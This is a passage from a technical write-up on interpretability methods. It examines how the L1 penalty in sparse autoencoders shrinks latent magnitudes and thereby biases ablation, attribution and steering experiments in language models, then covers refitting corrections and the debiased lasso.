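Ablating every active latent requires a separate run of the model for each. A cheaper method estimates all the effects from the gradient, which takes one backward pass. The estimated contribution of a latent is

f × (d · gradient).

Templeton and colleagues use this formula with the difference between two candidate tokens' logits as the output. The gradient comes from the unmodified model, so shrinkage doesn't affect it. But the formula multiplies the gradient by f, so attribution has the same proportional error as zero-ablation. If λ = 0.5, it omits 10 per cent of the contribution at strength 5 and 83 per cent at strength 0.6.

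Agreement between attribution and ablation can't validate the magnitudes of feature activations, because the same activation f appears in both quantities. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attributions and ablation effects, compared with 0.12 between activation magnitudes and ablation effects. This is good evidence that the linear approximation worked for the edits they made, but it doesn't show that the edits were the right size.

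Ranking latents by gradient alone avoids the problem. Tiwari and colleagues rank them by the average absolute gradient with respect to each magnitude, which measures sensitivity per unit. This ranking correlated at only 0.07 with the latents' average magnitudes. However, a latent with a steep gradient contributes little if it rarely fires, so dropping the magnitudes can discard useful information. When the same researchers selected latents by their relevance to the linear probe, ablation changed 17.6 per cent of answers if the selection took activations into account, compared with 6.1 per cent if it did not.

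### Discarding the error term or projecting out the direction

Some experiments replace x with the SAE's reconstruction and then change a latent's magnitude in it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) does this, setting a latent to evenly spaced values between minus its maximum and plus its maximum. The replacement drops the error term and the λ it contained, so setting an isolated latent to zero removes its feature completely.

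However, the edit also removes everything else in the error term, which can be much larger than the latent. Tiwari and colleagues kept the error term in their experiments, and ablating the set of shared latents removed 5.7 per cent of the activation's length. Their SAE's normalised squared error was 0.21, which implies an error term about 46 per cent as long as the activation. If they had discarded the error term, most of the change in x would have been unrelated to the latents under test.

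Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the intact reconstruction, both without the error term. The difference is again f d, so a linear output shows the same shortfall as before. In the saturating example, however, the intact reconstruction has h = 4 and the ablated one has h = 0, so y falls from 1 to 0, which is the full effect. But the model now runs on an altered activation in both conditions, and it may not behave as it normally does.

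*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) instead stores the error term and adds it back after the ablation. It measures the change in the magnitude of a latent in the next layer's SAE, so an L1 penalty could bias the result twice, once through the ablated latent and once through the measured one. The bias in the measured latent cancels if that latent fires both before and after the ablation. If the ablation stops it from firing, the reported change can be too small by up to λ.

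Projecting out the direction removes everything that x contains along d, regardless of f. The amount removed is exactly g for an isolated latent, but more when latents overlap. If two latents have least-squares magnitudes of 5 and 4 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5, projecting out the first direction removes 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, of which 2 comes from the second latent. The projection also changes tokens where the latent is silent but related latents fire. It therefore tests whether the model uses the direction, which is a broader question than whether it uses the latent's contribution.

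### How researchers choose steering strengths

Steering by adding αd requires a direction d and a coefficient α, neither of which depends on the SAE's reported magnitudes. In an extreme example, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*) took decoder directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and added them at layer 33, because steering worked better there. Errors in the SAE's magnitudes could not have affected the size of these edits.

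Magnitudes matter again when researchers use them as the unit of steering strength. Templeton and colleagues held (clamped) latents at multiples of their largest magnitude in the SAE's training data. They did this at every token and kept the error term.

The bias is proportionally small for strong latents. If λ = 0.5 and the true maximum is 20, the reported maximum is 19.5, and five times that is 97.5 instead of 100. The intervention therefore falls short by 2.5 per cent on a token where the latent was silent. On a token where it was already active, the error term adds back 0.5, so the final strength is 98. A latent with a true maximum of 2 would fall short by 25 per cent on a silent token.

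Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer a latent beyond its observed range to get interesting results, using multiples of its observed maximum between −10 and 10. They suspect this is because steering changes one latent but not the related latents that would normally fire with it. Shrinkage is unlikely to be the main reason, because the penalty would have to remove 80 per cent of the latent's peak strength for five times the reported maximum to equal the true maximum.

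More recent studies often choose the strength by its effect on the model's behaviour:

- Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp latents at fixed values from 100 to 575, in steps of 25. They choose a value for each latent by cross-validation, using ratings of fluency, instruction-following and whether the text includes the intended concept.
- McKenzie and colleagues look for the strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scores 30 out of 100 on average.
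- *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at 15 and lowers the strength by one until the output stops repeating itself, then averages the result over validation examples.

Such procedures absorb any error in the magnitudes, because they search for a result and keep whatever number produces it. Clamping does subtract the current f, so on a token where the latent already fires, the final strength is λ above the target. With λ = 0.5 and a target of 100, that is half a per cent. (The SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen use penalise the number of active latents instead of their magnitudes, so the problem doesn't arise there.)

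No single α suits every latent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives an example in which a latent whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary triggers refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. McKenzie and colleagues found that a uniform strength made some latents produce gibberish and had too little effect with others. Using the same α throughout a study keeps shrinkage out of the comparison between latents, but the results still depend on that choice.

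Another option is to scale the edit to the size of x. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares a fixed strength, a strength scaled to the residual stream, and a target change in the input to the latent's activation function. Scaling to the residual stream gave the best average score from a language-model judge, but a fixed strength more often produced large changes. The main experiments use a fixed α of 5. None of the three methods depends on the constant λ that the penalty subtracts, though an error in the encoder's slope would affect the third.

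Avoiding SAE magnitudes doesn't guarantee a realistic edit. *MoRFI* (2026) scales its edits by a factor calibrated for each layer on a general instruction data set. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits were 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as the shift in average activation that fine-tuning caused. This mismatch is much larger than the 10 to 25 per cent bias typical of reconstructions from L1-trained SAEs.

By contrast, *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength in proportion to the average non-zero magnitude in each model's SAE, so shrinkage in that average biases the steering strength too. Suppose two SAEs would both have an average magnitude of 4 without shrinkage, but a penalty lowers the first one's average to 3. A steering strength tuned on the first SAE would become a third larger when transferred to the second. If the penalty had reduced both averages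 by the same proportion, the error would cancel.

### Which conclusions are exposed

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests whether a set of latents is sufficient to produce a behaviour and whether it is necessary. The sufficiency test adds a fixed multiple of the latents' directions to the original model. The necessity test subtracts their reported contributions from the model after reinforcement learning. With an L1-trained SAE, shrinkage would affect only the necessity test. The study uses a TopK SAE, so this difference doesn't arise there.

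The conclusion most vulnerable to shrinkage is that a latent is unnecessary because ablating it had no effect. A clear ablation effect is safer evidence that the model depends on the latent, though the measured size of the effect may be wrong. Rankings of latents by ablation effect or attribution are also vulnerable, especially if they compare strong latents with weak ones, and so are claims that a few latents account for a given share of a behaviour.

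Some comparisons can tolerate a moderate bias. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a matching ablation still passes if its effect is in the same direction and half as large. Shrinkage of 20 per cent in one of the two SAEs would not change the result if the model responds linearly.

Shrinkage does not plausibly explain every small effect. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that ablating single latents changed a model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Assuming a linear response, an L1 penalty would have had to remove almost 99 per cent of a latent's magnitude to reduce a one-point effect to that size. This is unlikely for the 300 latents in the experiment, since the selection favoured active ones. Ablation could still miss a larger effect if the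 response levels off or other latents carry the same information.

Shrinkage can bias claims about steering "within the natural range" even when it doesn't affect the steering itself. Suppose a latent typically fires at strength 1 and λ = 0.5. Its reported average is 0.5, so setting it to that average on a token where it was inactive gives half its usual strength. Doubling the reported average looks like amplification but only restores the usual strength.

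In an experiment of this kind, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability without actionability*) trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on Qwen 2.5 7B and tried to correct the model's failures to recognise urgent medical cases. They clamped 20 hazard-associated latents at one and two times their average magnitude in cases the model had recognised. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections.

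Shrinkage could have made these edits too weak, but its size depends heavily on how the loss is scaled. With their L1 coefficient of 0.005, an isolated latent would lose 0.0025 if the loss sums the squared error over the activation's 3,584 entries, and about 9 if it averages. The edits may also have failed because 20 latents covered very little of what the model represented, since the SAE had 1,455 active latents on an average token. And if those 20 were already near their usual magnitudes in the missed cases, clamping them there would change almost nothing even without shrinkage. The failure of these edits is weak evidence about stronger ones. Basu and colleagues corrected 19 missed hazards by adding a large multiple of a different direction at a later layer, but lost four correct detections.

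Shrinkage does not bias results from adding a fixed αd or from patching between prompts on which the latent fires with the same overlaps. It matters when someone expresses α as a multiple of the latent's usual magnitude.

### The missing before-and-after test

No preprint appears to compare the effects of ablating single latents before and after refitting their magnitudes. Shrinkage has changed a conclusion about crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on two models, but that is a different kind of experiment.

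*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) comes closest to testing how shrinkage affects ablation. In a small artificial model with known features, refitting raised the latent magnitudes of an L1-trained SAE by 22.5 per cent on average and left those of a TopK SAE almost unchanged. Bal warns that the bias matters for anyone who ranks latents by magnitude or compares their strength across inputs. But the study's ablations in the artificial model use only TopK SAEs. It also ablates latents in a published L1-trained SAE for GPT-2 small, but only at their reported magnitudes, without comparing a refitted version. If the output responded linearly to edits, making every edit 22.5 per cent larger would increase every ablation effect by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged. We can't infer from the average whether the ranking would change, because that depends on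 how much the correction varies between latents and how the output changes with the size of the edit.

A direct test would need to ablate the same latents on the same tokens with both sets of magnitudes. Refitting doesn't change where a latent fires, but it can change where it fires most strongly, because overlaps differ from token to token. Using different tokens could alter the measured effects, as Noël's comparison of six SAEs for Gemma-2-2B shows. The SAEs started from the same weights and differed in one training choice each, but any two had the same strongest token for only 13.9 per cent of latents. Differences between the SAEs on particular latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects when each SAE was tested on its own strongest tokens, and for almost none when all six were tested on the same tokens.

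## Refitting magnitudes with the support held fixed

The L1 penalty is useful for choosing which latents are active but biases their magnitudes. The simplest correction is to keep the chosen latents and re-estimate their magnitudes without the penalty. Statisticians have long done the same in regression by running a lasso, keeping the predictors with non-zero coefficients, and fitting ordinary least squares on those predictors alone.

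Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, derived error rates for refitting. Suppose s of p candidate predictors matter, there are n observations, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The lasso's error in the fitted values is of order σ√(s log p / n). If the lasso selects exactly the predictors that matter, refitting gives the same estimate as knowing them in advance, and the error drops to order σ√(s/n). If it selects all of them and relatively few others, refitting still beats the lasso's rate. If it misses some, refitting generally matches the lasso's rate, because the missed predictors tend to have small coefficients.

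For an SAE, n is the number of entries in the activation and p is the number of latents. With 2,048 latents, √log p is about 2.8, so refitting could help a good deal if the support is right, but we can't expect the support to be exactly right. Belloni and Chernozhukov's sufficient condition for perfect selection requires the true coefficients to be well away from zero and every pair of predictors to have a cosine below 1/(5s), where s is the number of features present. By the Welch bound, some pair among 2,048 directions in 512 dimensions must have a cosine of at least 0.038 in absolute value, so the condition fails whenever six or more features are present.

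The guarantees also mainly concern the fitted values, which for an SAE are the reconstruction. An ablation depends on the magnitude of a single latent, and a reconstruction can be good even when the total magnitude is divided wrongly between latents with similar directions.

### The relaxed lasso

A penalty strong enough to keep irrelevant predictors out also shrinks the relevant ones. Meinshausen (2007), in *Relaxed Lasso*, observed that choosing the penalty by cross-validation selects many noise variables, and proposed using one penalty, λ, to select the predictors and a weaker one to estimate their coefficients. When the predictors are orthogonal, the method spans the range between soft thresholding, which shrinks each surviving coefficient by λ, and hard thresholding, which leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged.

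Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simpler version that averages the lasso and least-squares coefficients. In the notation used here, with weight w on the lasso, it gives

f_relaxed = w f + (1 − w) f_LS = f_LS − wλG⁻¹**1**.

Setting w to 1 keeps all the shrinkage, and setting it to 0 removes it. In their simulations, the lasso predicted better when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and best-subset selection, which doesn't shrink, did better when the signal was strong. The relaxed lasso did about as well as the better method in both cases.

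Hastie and colleagues consider it rare for a regression on noisy observational data to explain half the variance. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 per cent, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.9 if we treat the whole error term as noise. SAE activations have a strong signal by that standard, which favours a small w. The comparison is loose, though, because an SAE's error term also contains features that the dictionary lacks or the encoder missed, and these don't behave like random noise.

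The relaxed lasso is still a respected method, and *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) uses it as the main bias-corrected benchmark in its simulations. But the relaxed lasso takes its support from the lasso, so it inherits the lasso's selection mistakes, as *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out.

### One multiplier per latent

Wright and Sharkey brought refitting to SAEs. They inserted a multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trained some of the SAE's parameters on 100 million tokens without the L1 penalty. The table gives their results for Pythia-70M, averaged over its six layers. The perplexity gap is how much the model's perplexity rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

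| Parameters trained | Fall in squared error | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty kept | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder offset and directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The multipliers alone account for about two thirds of the best result. The last row reflects changes in the latents' directions as well as their magnitudes. The average cosine between a latent's old and new directions was 0.983.

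A small improvement in reconstruction can improve the model's predictions a lot. In layer 1, the full version cut squared error by only 3 per cent but lowered perplexity from 93.8 to 78.8.

Wright and Sharkey also tried three versions that trained parts of the encoder, and the number of active latents rose sharply in all three. Training the encoder's offset alone was enough to cause this increase. When a latent's product with the error term, dⱼ·r, lies between zero and λ, only the penalty keeps the latent inactive. Without the penalty, training lowers the encoder's thresholds and these latents activate.

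With the encoder frozen, the support can't change, but a multiplier can't undo a constant subtraction either. Suppose that a latent has a true magnitude of 1 on one token and 5 on another, and that the SAE reports 0.5 and 4.5. The best single multiplier is

(0.5 × 1 + 4.5 × 5) / (0.5² + 4.5²) = 23 / 20.5 = 1.12.

This multiplier raises the strong magnitude to 5.05 and the weak one to 0.56. The squared error falls by 61 per cent, but the weak magnitude is still 44 per cent too small. If weak activations were nine times as common as strong ones, the best multiplier would be 1.2, and the corrected magnitudes would be 0.6 and 5.4.

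For a converged L1-trained SAE, we can find the multiplier without further training. If we adjust one latent and leave the others alone, the best value is 1 + E[fⱼ(dⱼ·r)]/E[fⱼ²]. The averaged condition derived earlier says that the numerator equals λE[fⱼ], so the multiplier is

1 + λE[fⱼ]/E[fⱼ²].

In the example, λ is 0.5, the average magnitude is 2.5 and the average square is 10.25, which again gives a multiplier of 1.12. The multiplier fully corrects a latent that always fires at the same strength. The more a latent's strength varies, the more the multiplier depends on the tokens where it fires most strongly.

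A multiplier is therefore better suited to comparing latents with each other than to comparing one latent across tokens, since it changes all of that latent's magnitudes by the same proportion. (Latent Scaling, the method behind the crosscoder result mentioned earlier, also fits one multiplier per latent by least squares.)

### Least squares on each token

To correct weak and strong activations separately, we have to refit the magnitudes on each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to test for shrinkage. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, and searched for the non-negative magnitudes of those latents that minimised the squared error, keeping the decoder fixed. They used projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then sets any negative magnitude to zero.

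In SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, refitting tended to raise the magnitudes. In TopK SAEs, which have no penalty, the changes were smaller and were split about equally between increases and decreases. Reconstruction and next-token prediction improved noticeably in both kinds.

Bal found the 22.5 per cent rise by repeating this test in July 2026. The toy model represents 32 features in 8 dimensions, and the SAEs have about four active latents per input.

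| SAE | Change in average active magnitude | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The first column is the evidence of shrinkage. Refitting can't raise squared error, because the original magnitudes are among the candidates, and it lowers the error whenever the encoder was imprecise for any reason. Suppose a latent has strength 5 on two tokens. One encoder outputs 4.5 and 5.5, and another outputs 4.5 both times. Refitting changes all four values to 5 and removes the same amount of error for each encoder, but the average magnitude rises only for the second, which has a systematic bias.

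The same contrast follows from the earlier rescaling argument for encoders. Without a penalty, the weighted average of dⱼ·r is zero instead of λ, so a TopK encoder's activations can be wrong on every token but do not tend to be too low overall.

The large fall in the toy TopK SAE's error is also partly due to the small number of dimensions. If an error term pointed in a random direction, least squares on k independent directions in d dimensions would remove k/d of its squared length on average. That fraction is half for four latents in eight dimensions, but only about a tenth for the 50 or so active latents of a typical SAE on Pythia-70M.

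Bal's percentages are a poor guide to language models for another reason. If we apply them to the average losses Bal reports for the two kinds of SAE, the refitted L1 SAE reconstructs better than the TopK SAE, whether or not the TopK SAE is also refitted. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that refitting closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs. Since refitting corrects only the magnitudes, the rest of that gap must come from differences in the dictionaries and in which latents fire.

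### Adding the penalty back

We can also correct the magnitudes by adding back the λG⁻¹**1** that the penalty subtracted. For an isolated latent, this means adding λ.

Comparing this with a full refit makes clear what it assumes. Let q list the products dⱼ·r for the active latents. Ignoring the limit at zero, the refitted magnitudes are

f_LS = f + G⁻¹q.

In an exact lasso solution, every entry of q is λ, so the two corrections agree. With a trained encoder, the entries equal λ only on average. For an isolated latent of strength 5 with λ = 0.5, the lasso gives 4.5. If the encoder outputs 4.2, adding λ gives 4.7, and if it outputs 4.8, adding λ gives 5.3. Refitting gives 5 in both cases.

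The formula is still useful if a study saved the magnitudes and the dictionary but not the activations, though it requires λ on the scale used here. When x is available, the average of dⱼ·r over a latent's active tokens, weighted by magnitude, should be close to the λ computed from the loss. If it is far off, either the scaling is wrong or training hadn't converged.

### Replacing the encoder

The encoder's imprecision is a separate problem from shrinkage. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the term "amortisation gap" for the difference between the sparse code the encoder computes in one pass and the best one a solver could find. Inference-time optimisation closes the gap by keeping the dictionary, discarding the encoder, and solving for the magnitudes on each new activation.

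Whether this also removes shrinkage depends on what the solver minimises. In the paper's version, it minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, so a perfect solver would return the lasso solution, with its full bias. The paper reports tests on synthetic data with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. Optimisation that started from the encoder's answer recovered the true codes best, and a multilayer encoder scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the usual linear-plus-ReLU one. The score was the correlation between true and recovered magnitudes, which doesn't change if every magnitude is too small by the same proportion, so these results are much better evidence about the encoder than about shrinkage.

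On GPT-2 small, the multilayer encoder had a lower reconstruction error than the standard encoder (0.055 against 0.061, as a share of variance) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier for a language model to explain. An iterative solver did worse. After 100 steps per batch, none of its magnitudes was exactly zero, so the size of the support depended on the chosen cut-off. The paper attributes the solver's lower scores partly to an implementation that wasn't tuned for the scale of the experiment.

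Greedy methods need no penalty. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, describes three:

- Matching pursuit picks the direction with the largest product with the remaining error, subtracts its contribution, and repeats until it has the desired number of latents. It never revises an earlier magnitude, which causes errors when directions overlap.
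- Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen magnitudes by least squares after each pick.
- Gradient pursuit replaces that refit with a single gradient step of the best length, then sets negative magnitudes to zero. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs well on the chips used for language models.

Orthogonal matching pursuit does not shrink magnitudes on its final support, and gradient pursuit approximates it, but both choose a new support rather than keep the encoder's. The Google DeepMind team noted that SAE encoders produce many small activations that contribute little to the reconstruction, whereas gradient pursuit tends to give any latent it uses a substantial magnitude. The team also found that gradient pursuit reconstructed activations better than refitting magnitudes on the encoder's support did, so part of the improvement comes from picking different latents.

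This makes inference-time optimisation a poor correction for an existing ablation study. Researchers usually interpret a latent from the texts on which the encoder makes it fire. If a solver makes it fire on different texts, that interpretation may no longer hold. The team did not recommend the method as a drop-in replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study of interpretability.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) goes further and does without a trained encoder. Its dictionary consists of activations the model produced on particular prompts, and it computes their magnitudes with matching pursuit. Training takes minutes, compared with hours for an SAE. In Pythia models, replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. In Gemma-2, the harm was substantially greater than with SAEs.

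### When refitting makes a magnitude worse

Refitting treats every latent in the support as real. Suppose a feature is absent from a token but interference from other features contributes 0.6 along its latent's direction. With λ = 0.5, the SAE gives 0.1 and refitting gives 0.6. A latent whose true strength is 0.6 produces the same two numbers, so its own magnitude on that token can't distinguish the two cases. Shrinkage keeps false members of the support small, which is also why the lasso does well when noise is high. Removing it corrects the real weak latents but also enlarges the false ones by the same amount.

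The penalty can also add a false latent to the support. In the earlier example, d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and d₃ has a cosine of 0.6 with both. If least squares on all three gives 5, 5 and −0.4, the lasso with λ = 1 returns 3.57, 3.57 and 0.31. The third latent fires only because using it in place of some of the other two lowers the penalty. Non-negative refitting sets it to zero and gives the others 4.76 each. Refitting can therefore remove latents from the support, but it can't add any.

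A latent missing from the support causes the opposite error. The active latents absorb part of its contribution, as in the earlier example where least squares gave 5.25 for a latent of strength 5. A refit can't make the missing latent fire, even if the dictionary contains its direction. Bal found latents that failed to fire when they should have, even where the direction was almost a perfect match.

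Refitted magnitudes are unstable when active directions overlap strongly. If two active directions have a cosine of 0.95, an extra 0.2 in x·d₁ with no change in x·d₂ changes their least-squares magnitudes by +2.05 and −1.95, although the sum changes by only 0.1. A trained encoder usually responds more smoothly, so refitting such a pair replaces a stable, biased estimate with an unstable one. Ablating the two latents together is safer, because the data determine their combined contribution much better than how it divides between them.

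Refitting also makes a latent's magnitude jump from zero to λ as its strength passes λ, whereas the lasso magnitude grows gradually from zero. This jump can cause large errors when patching between prompts. If λ is 0.5 and an isolated latent has strength 0.49 on one prompt and 0.51 on the other, the lasso magnitudes are 0 and 0.01, and the refitted ones are 0 and 0.51. The true difference is 0.02, so the uncorrected patch is wrong by 0.01 and the refitted patch by 0.49. For latents close to the threshold, it would be better to refit both prompts on the union of their supports and patch the difference in magnitudes, which is 0.02 here.

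More active latents give least squares more freedom to fit whatever is left in x. Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,455 active latents in 3,584 dimensions, where refitting could absorb about 41 per cent of a random error term's squared length. A large fall in reconstruction error would therefore be weak evidence that the individual magnitudes had improved.

### A recipe for ablation

For a standard L1-trained SAE with a moderate L0, non-negative least squares on each token is the most direct correction. It uses the actual error term, corrects weak and strong activations separately, and leaves the encoder's choice of active latents almost unchanged. With 50 active latents, each token requires solving for 50 unknowns, which takes little compute compared with running the language model.

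1. Run the model on the prompt and save x at the token and layer of interest. Run the encoder and save the support S and the reported magnitudes f.
2. Find the non-negative magnitudes f̃ that minimise ‖x − b − Σ f̃ⱼdⱼ‖², where the sum runs over S. Keep the decoder and its offset b as they were.
3. Look up the target latent's diagonal entry in G⁻¹. This is the factor by which overlap multiplies the variance of its magnitude. It is 1 for an isolated latent and about 10 for one of a pair with a cosine of 0.95. If it is large, ablate the overlapping latents as a group.
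4. Compare f̃ − f with λG⁻¹**1**, averaged over many tokens. If the two differ greatly, something other than shrinkage is responsible for much of the change.
5. Subtract f̃ⱼdⱼ from x and run the rest of the model. Don't refit the remaining latents after the subtraction, since they would absorb part of what the ablation had changed.
6. Repeat the ablation with the reported magnitude fⱼ, on the same tokens, and publish both effects. A few edits between the two sizes will show whether the output responds linearly over that range.

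In mean-ablation, the average that replaces a feature's activation must also be computed from refitted magnitudes, or the two will be on different scales. Likewise, if a steering experiment uses multiples of a feature's maximum activation, that maximum must come from refitted magnitudes.

If refitting sets the target latent to zero, the edit in step 5 changes nothing. Such a token should stay in the results with an effect of zero, because dropping it would leave only the tokens on which the latent still seemed to be present after refitting. Belloni and Chernozhukov's thresholding method can help check how much the conclusion depends on weak members of the support. It drops the smallest coefficients and refits the rest, for as long as the fit remains at least as good as the original lasso's. They prefer a stricter version that keeps half of the improvement from refitting, and in their simulations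 this version beat plain refitting whenever the lasso had selected too many predictors. Applied to an SAE, the method would show whether the target latent survives when the weakest members are dropped, and whether its magnitude changes.

The usual least-squares standard errors don't apply to f̃, because the same activation determines both which latents are in the support and their refitted magnitudes.

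## The debiased lasso and whether it carries over to activations

Statisticians developed the debiased lasso to get valid error bars without treating the selected support as known. It corrects each lasso estimate by adding a term computed from the residual, which is the part of the response that the lasso fit doesn't explain.

In the usual notation, Y = Xθ + W, where Y holds n responses, X has a row for each response and a column for each of p predictors, θ holds the unknown coefficients, and W is noise. The columns of X have length √n. The lasso estimate θ̂ minimises (1/2n)‖Y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖₁, and the debiased estimate is

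θ̂ᵈ = θ̂ + (1/n)MXᵀ(Y − Xθ̂),

where M is a p × p matrix that the statistician chooses.

Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, derived this as a one-step correction to an initial estimate. Van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, derived essentially the same estimator from the condition that holds at the lasso's minimum, which shows more directly why it works. At the minimum, the product of the residual with each selected column, divided by n, equals λ, or −λ if the coefficient is negative. (This is the earlier condition dⱼ·r = λ in different units.) These products measure how strongly the penalty pulls each coefficient toward zero, and M converts them into changes in the coefficients.

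With a single predictor, M is 1 and the correction simply adds λ back. With several correlated predictors, each product mixes the shortfalls of many coefficients, and M has to separate them. Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. Substituting Xθ + W for Y gives

θ̂ᵈ − θ = (1/n)MXᵀW + (MΣ̂ − I)(θ − θ̂).

The first term is a weighted sum of the noise, so it is centred on zero and approximately normal. The second is leftover bias, which would be zero if M were the inverse of Σ̂, but Σ̂ has no inverse when p exceeds n. Zhang and Zhang explain geometrically that isolating one coefficient requires a vector perpendicular to every other column but not to that coefficient's own column, and no such vector exists once the other columns span the whole space. Some bias is then unavoidable, but it is the product of MΣ̂ − I and the lasso's errors, so it can be negligible if the entries of both are small.

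### Choosing M and forming an interval

Zhang and Zhang regress each column on all the others with a second lasso and use the residual as the separating vector. They choose the second lasso's penalty by tracking two numbers that depend only on X, one that bounds the bias and one that scales the noise. In their simulations they accepted up to 25 per cent more noise in exchange for less bias. Van de Geer and colleagues also use these regressions. Their theory requires the inverse of the predictors' population covariance matrix to have few non-zero entries in each row, which roughly means that each predictor depends directly on only a few others.

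Javanmard and Montanari (2014) dropped that requirement in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*. They observed that M doesn't have to estimate the inverse covariance well, as long as it keeps the leftover bias small. For each row of M, they minimise the variance of the noise term while keeping every entry in that row of MΣ̂ − I at most μ in absolute value, where I is the identity matrix and μ is a tolerance the user sets. If any row has no solution, the algorithm sets all of M to I.

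All these versions lead to the same form of 95 per cent interval:

θ̂ᵈⱼ ± 1.96 σ̂ √((MΣ̂Mᵀ)ⱼⱼ / n),

where σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of the noise.

The debiased lasso's interval is valid even when some nonzero coefficients are weak, though the interval for a weak coefficient will often include zero. Least-squares inference on the predictors the lasso selects usually needs every nonzero coefficient to be strong, because it relies on the lasso having selected exactly the right predictors. Zhang and Zhang put the minimum strength for exact selection at ½σ√(2 log p / n) or more.

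### What the interval assumes

The main theorems assume three things.

- **Sparsity.** The number of non-zero coefficients, s, must be small compared with √n / log p. This follows from the sizes of the two error terms: the leftover bias is of order s log p / n and the noise is of order 1/√n.
- **Design.** The rows of X are independent draws from a population, and the covariance matrix of that population has a smallest eigenvalue well above zero.
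- **Noise.** The noise is independent of X and has mean zero and constant variance. It need not be normal if M also satisfies a limit on how much any single observation can contribute.

Later work relaxes the sparsity condition in some cases. Bellec and Zhang (2019), in *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models*, review results for Gaussian predictors. If the population covariance is known, s can grow to about n^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Beyond that, the correction must be multiplied by 1/(1 − k/n), where k is the number of predictors the lasso selected. If the covariance is unknown and s log p / √n grows without limit, no estimator can reach the usual precision without further assumptions.

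Li (2017), *Debiasing the Debiased Lasso with Bootstrap*, gives the usual requirement as n ≫ (s log p)². Li simulates new responses from the fitted model, repeats the procedure on them, and uses the results to estimate the remaining bias. The squared condition then applies only to the number of weak coefficients, because the bootstrap removes the bias that strong ones cause. But the method also requires that the irrelevant predictors not resemble combinations of the relevant ones too closely. The earlier three-latent example breaks this condition. When d₁ and d₂ are active and d₃ has a cosine of 0.6 with both, the least-squares weights of d₃ on the other two sum to 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

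### Coverage in simulations

*Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) replicated six of Javanmard and Montanari's simulations. Each had 10 or 30 non-zero coefficients of size 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, and Smith drew new noise 20 times. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 95.8 to 97.1 per cent of the time across all coefficients, and 94.5 to 98.5 per cent of the time for the non-zero ones.

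This is encouraging, but it isn't a hard test. Smith used 1,000 observations and 600 predictors, so ordinary least squares would have worked too. Each predictor had a correlation of 0.1 with ten others and was uncorrelated with the rest. Smith recommends that future simulations use more strongly correlated predictors.

The original simulations were probably harder. Javanmard and Montanari label the same settings n = 1,000 and p = 600, but their averages fit only p = 1,000. In one setting, coverage was 90.00 per cent for the 10 non-zero coefficients and 98.18 per cent for the others. The overall average would be 98.10 per cent with 1,000 coefficients, which matches the reported figure, but 98.04 per cent with 600. If the two numbers were swapped, the original simulations had 1,000 predictors and only 600 observations. Over all 12 settings, average coverage was 96.6 to 98.1 per cent, but coverage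 of the non-zero coefficients ranged from 90 to 100 per cent, partly by chance because there were so few noise draws.

Battey and Reid (2022), in *On inference in high-dimensional regression*, are more critical. Their examples often violated Javanmard and Montanari's limit μ, and they call the fallback to M = I problematic because the guarantees depend on that limit. They also tested van de Geer and colleagues' version on real expression levels of 4,088 genes in 71 samples, with artificial responses that depended on five of the genes. Nominal 95 per cent intervals had a median coverage of 99.8 per cent, so they were longer than necessary. In a simpler setting with predictors on similar scales, average coverage was close to nominal, but coverage was systematically off for the predictors with real effects. Researchers usually care about those predictors, so good average coverage over thousands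 of mostly zero coefficients is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable for them.

### Applying the correction to one activation

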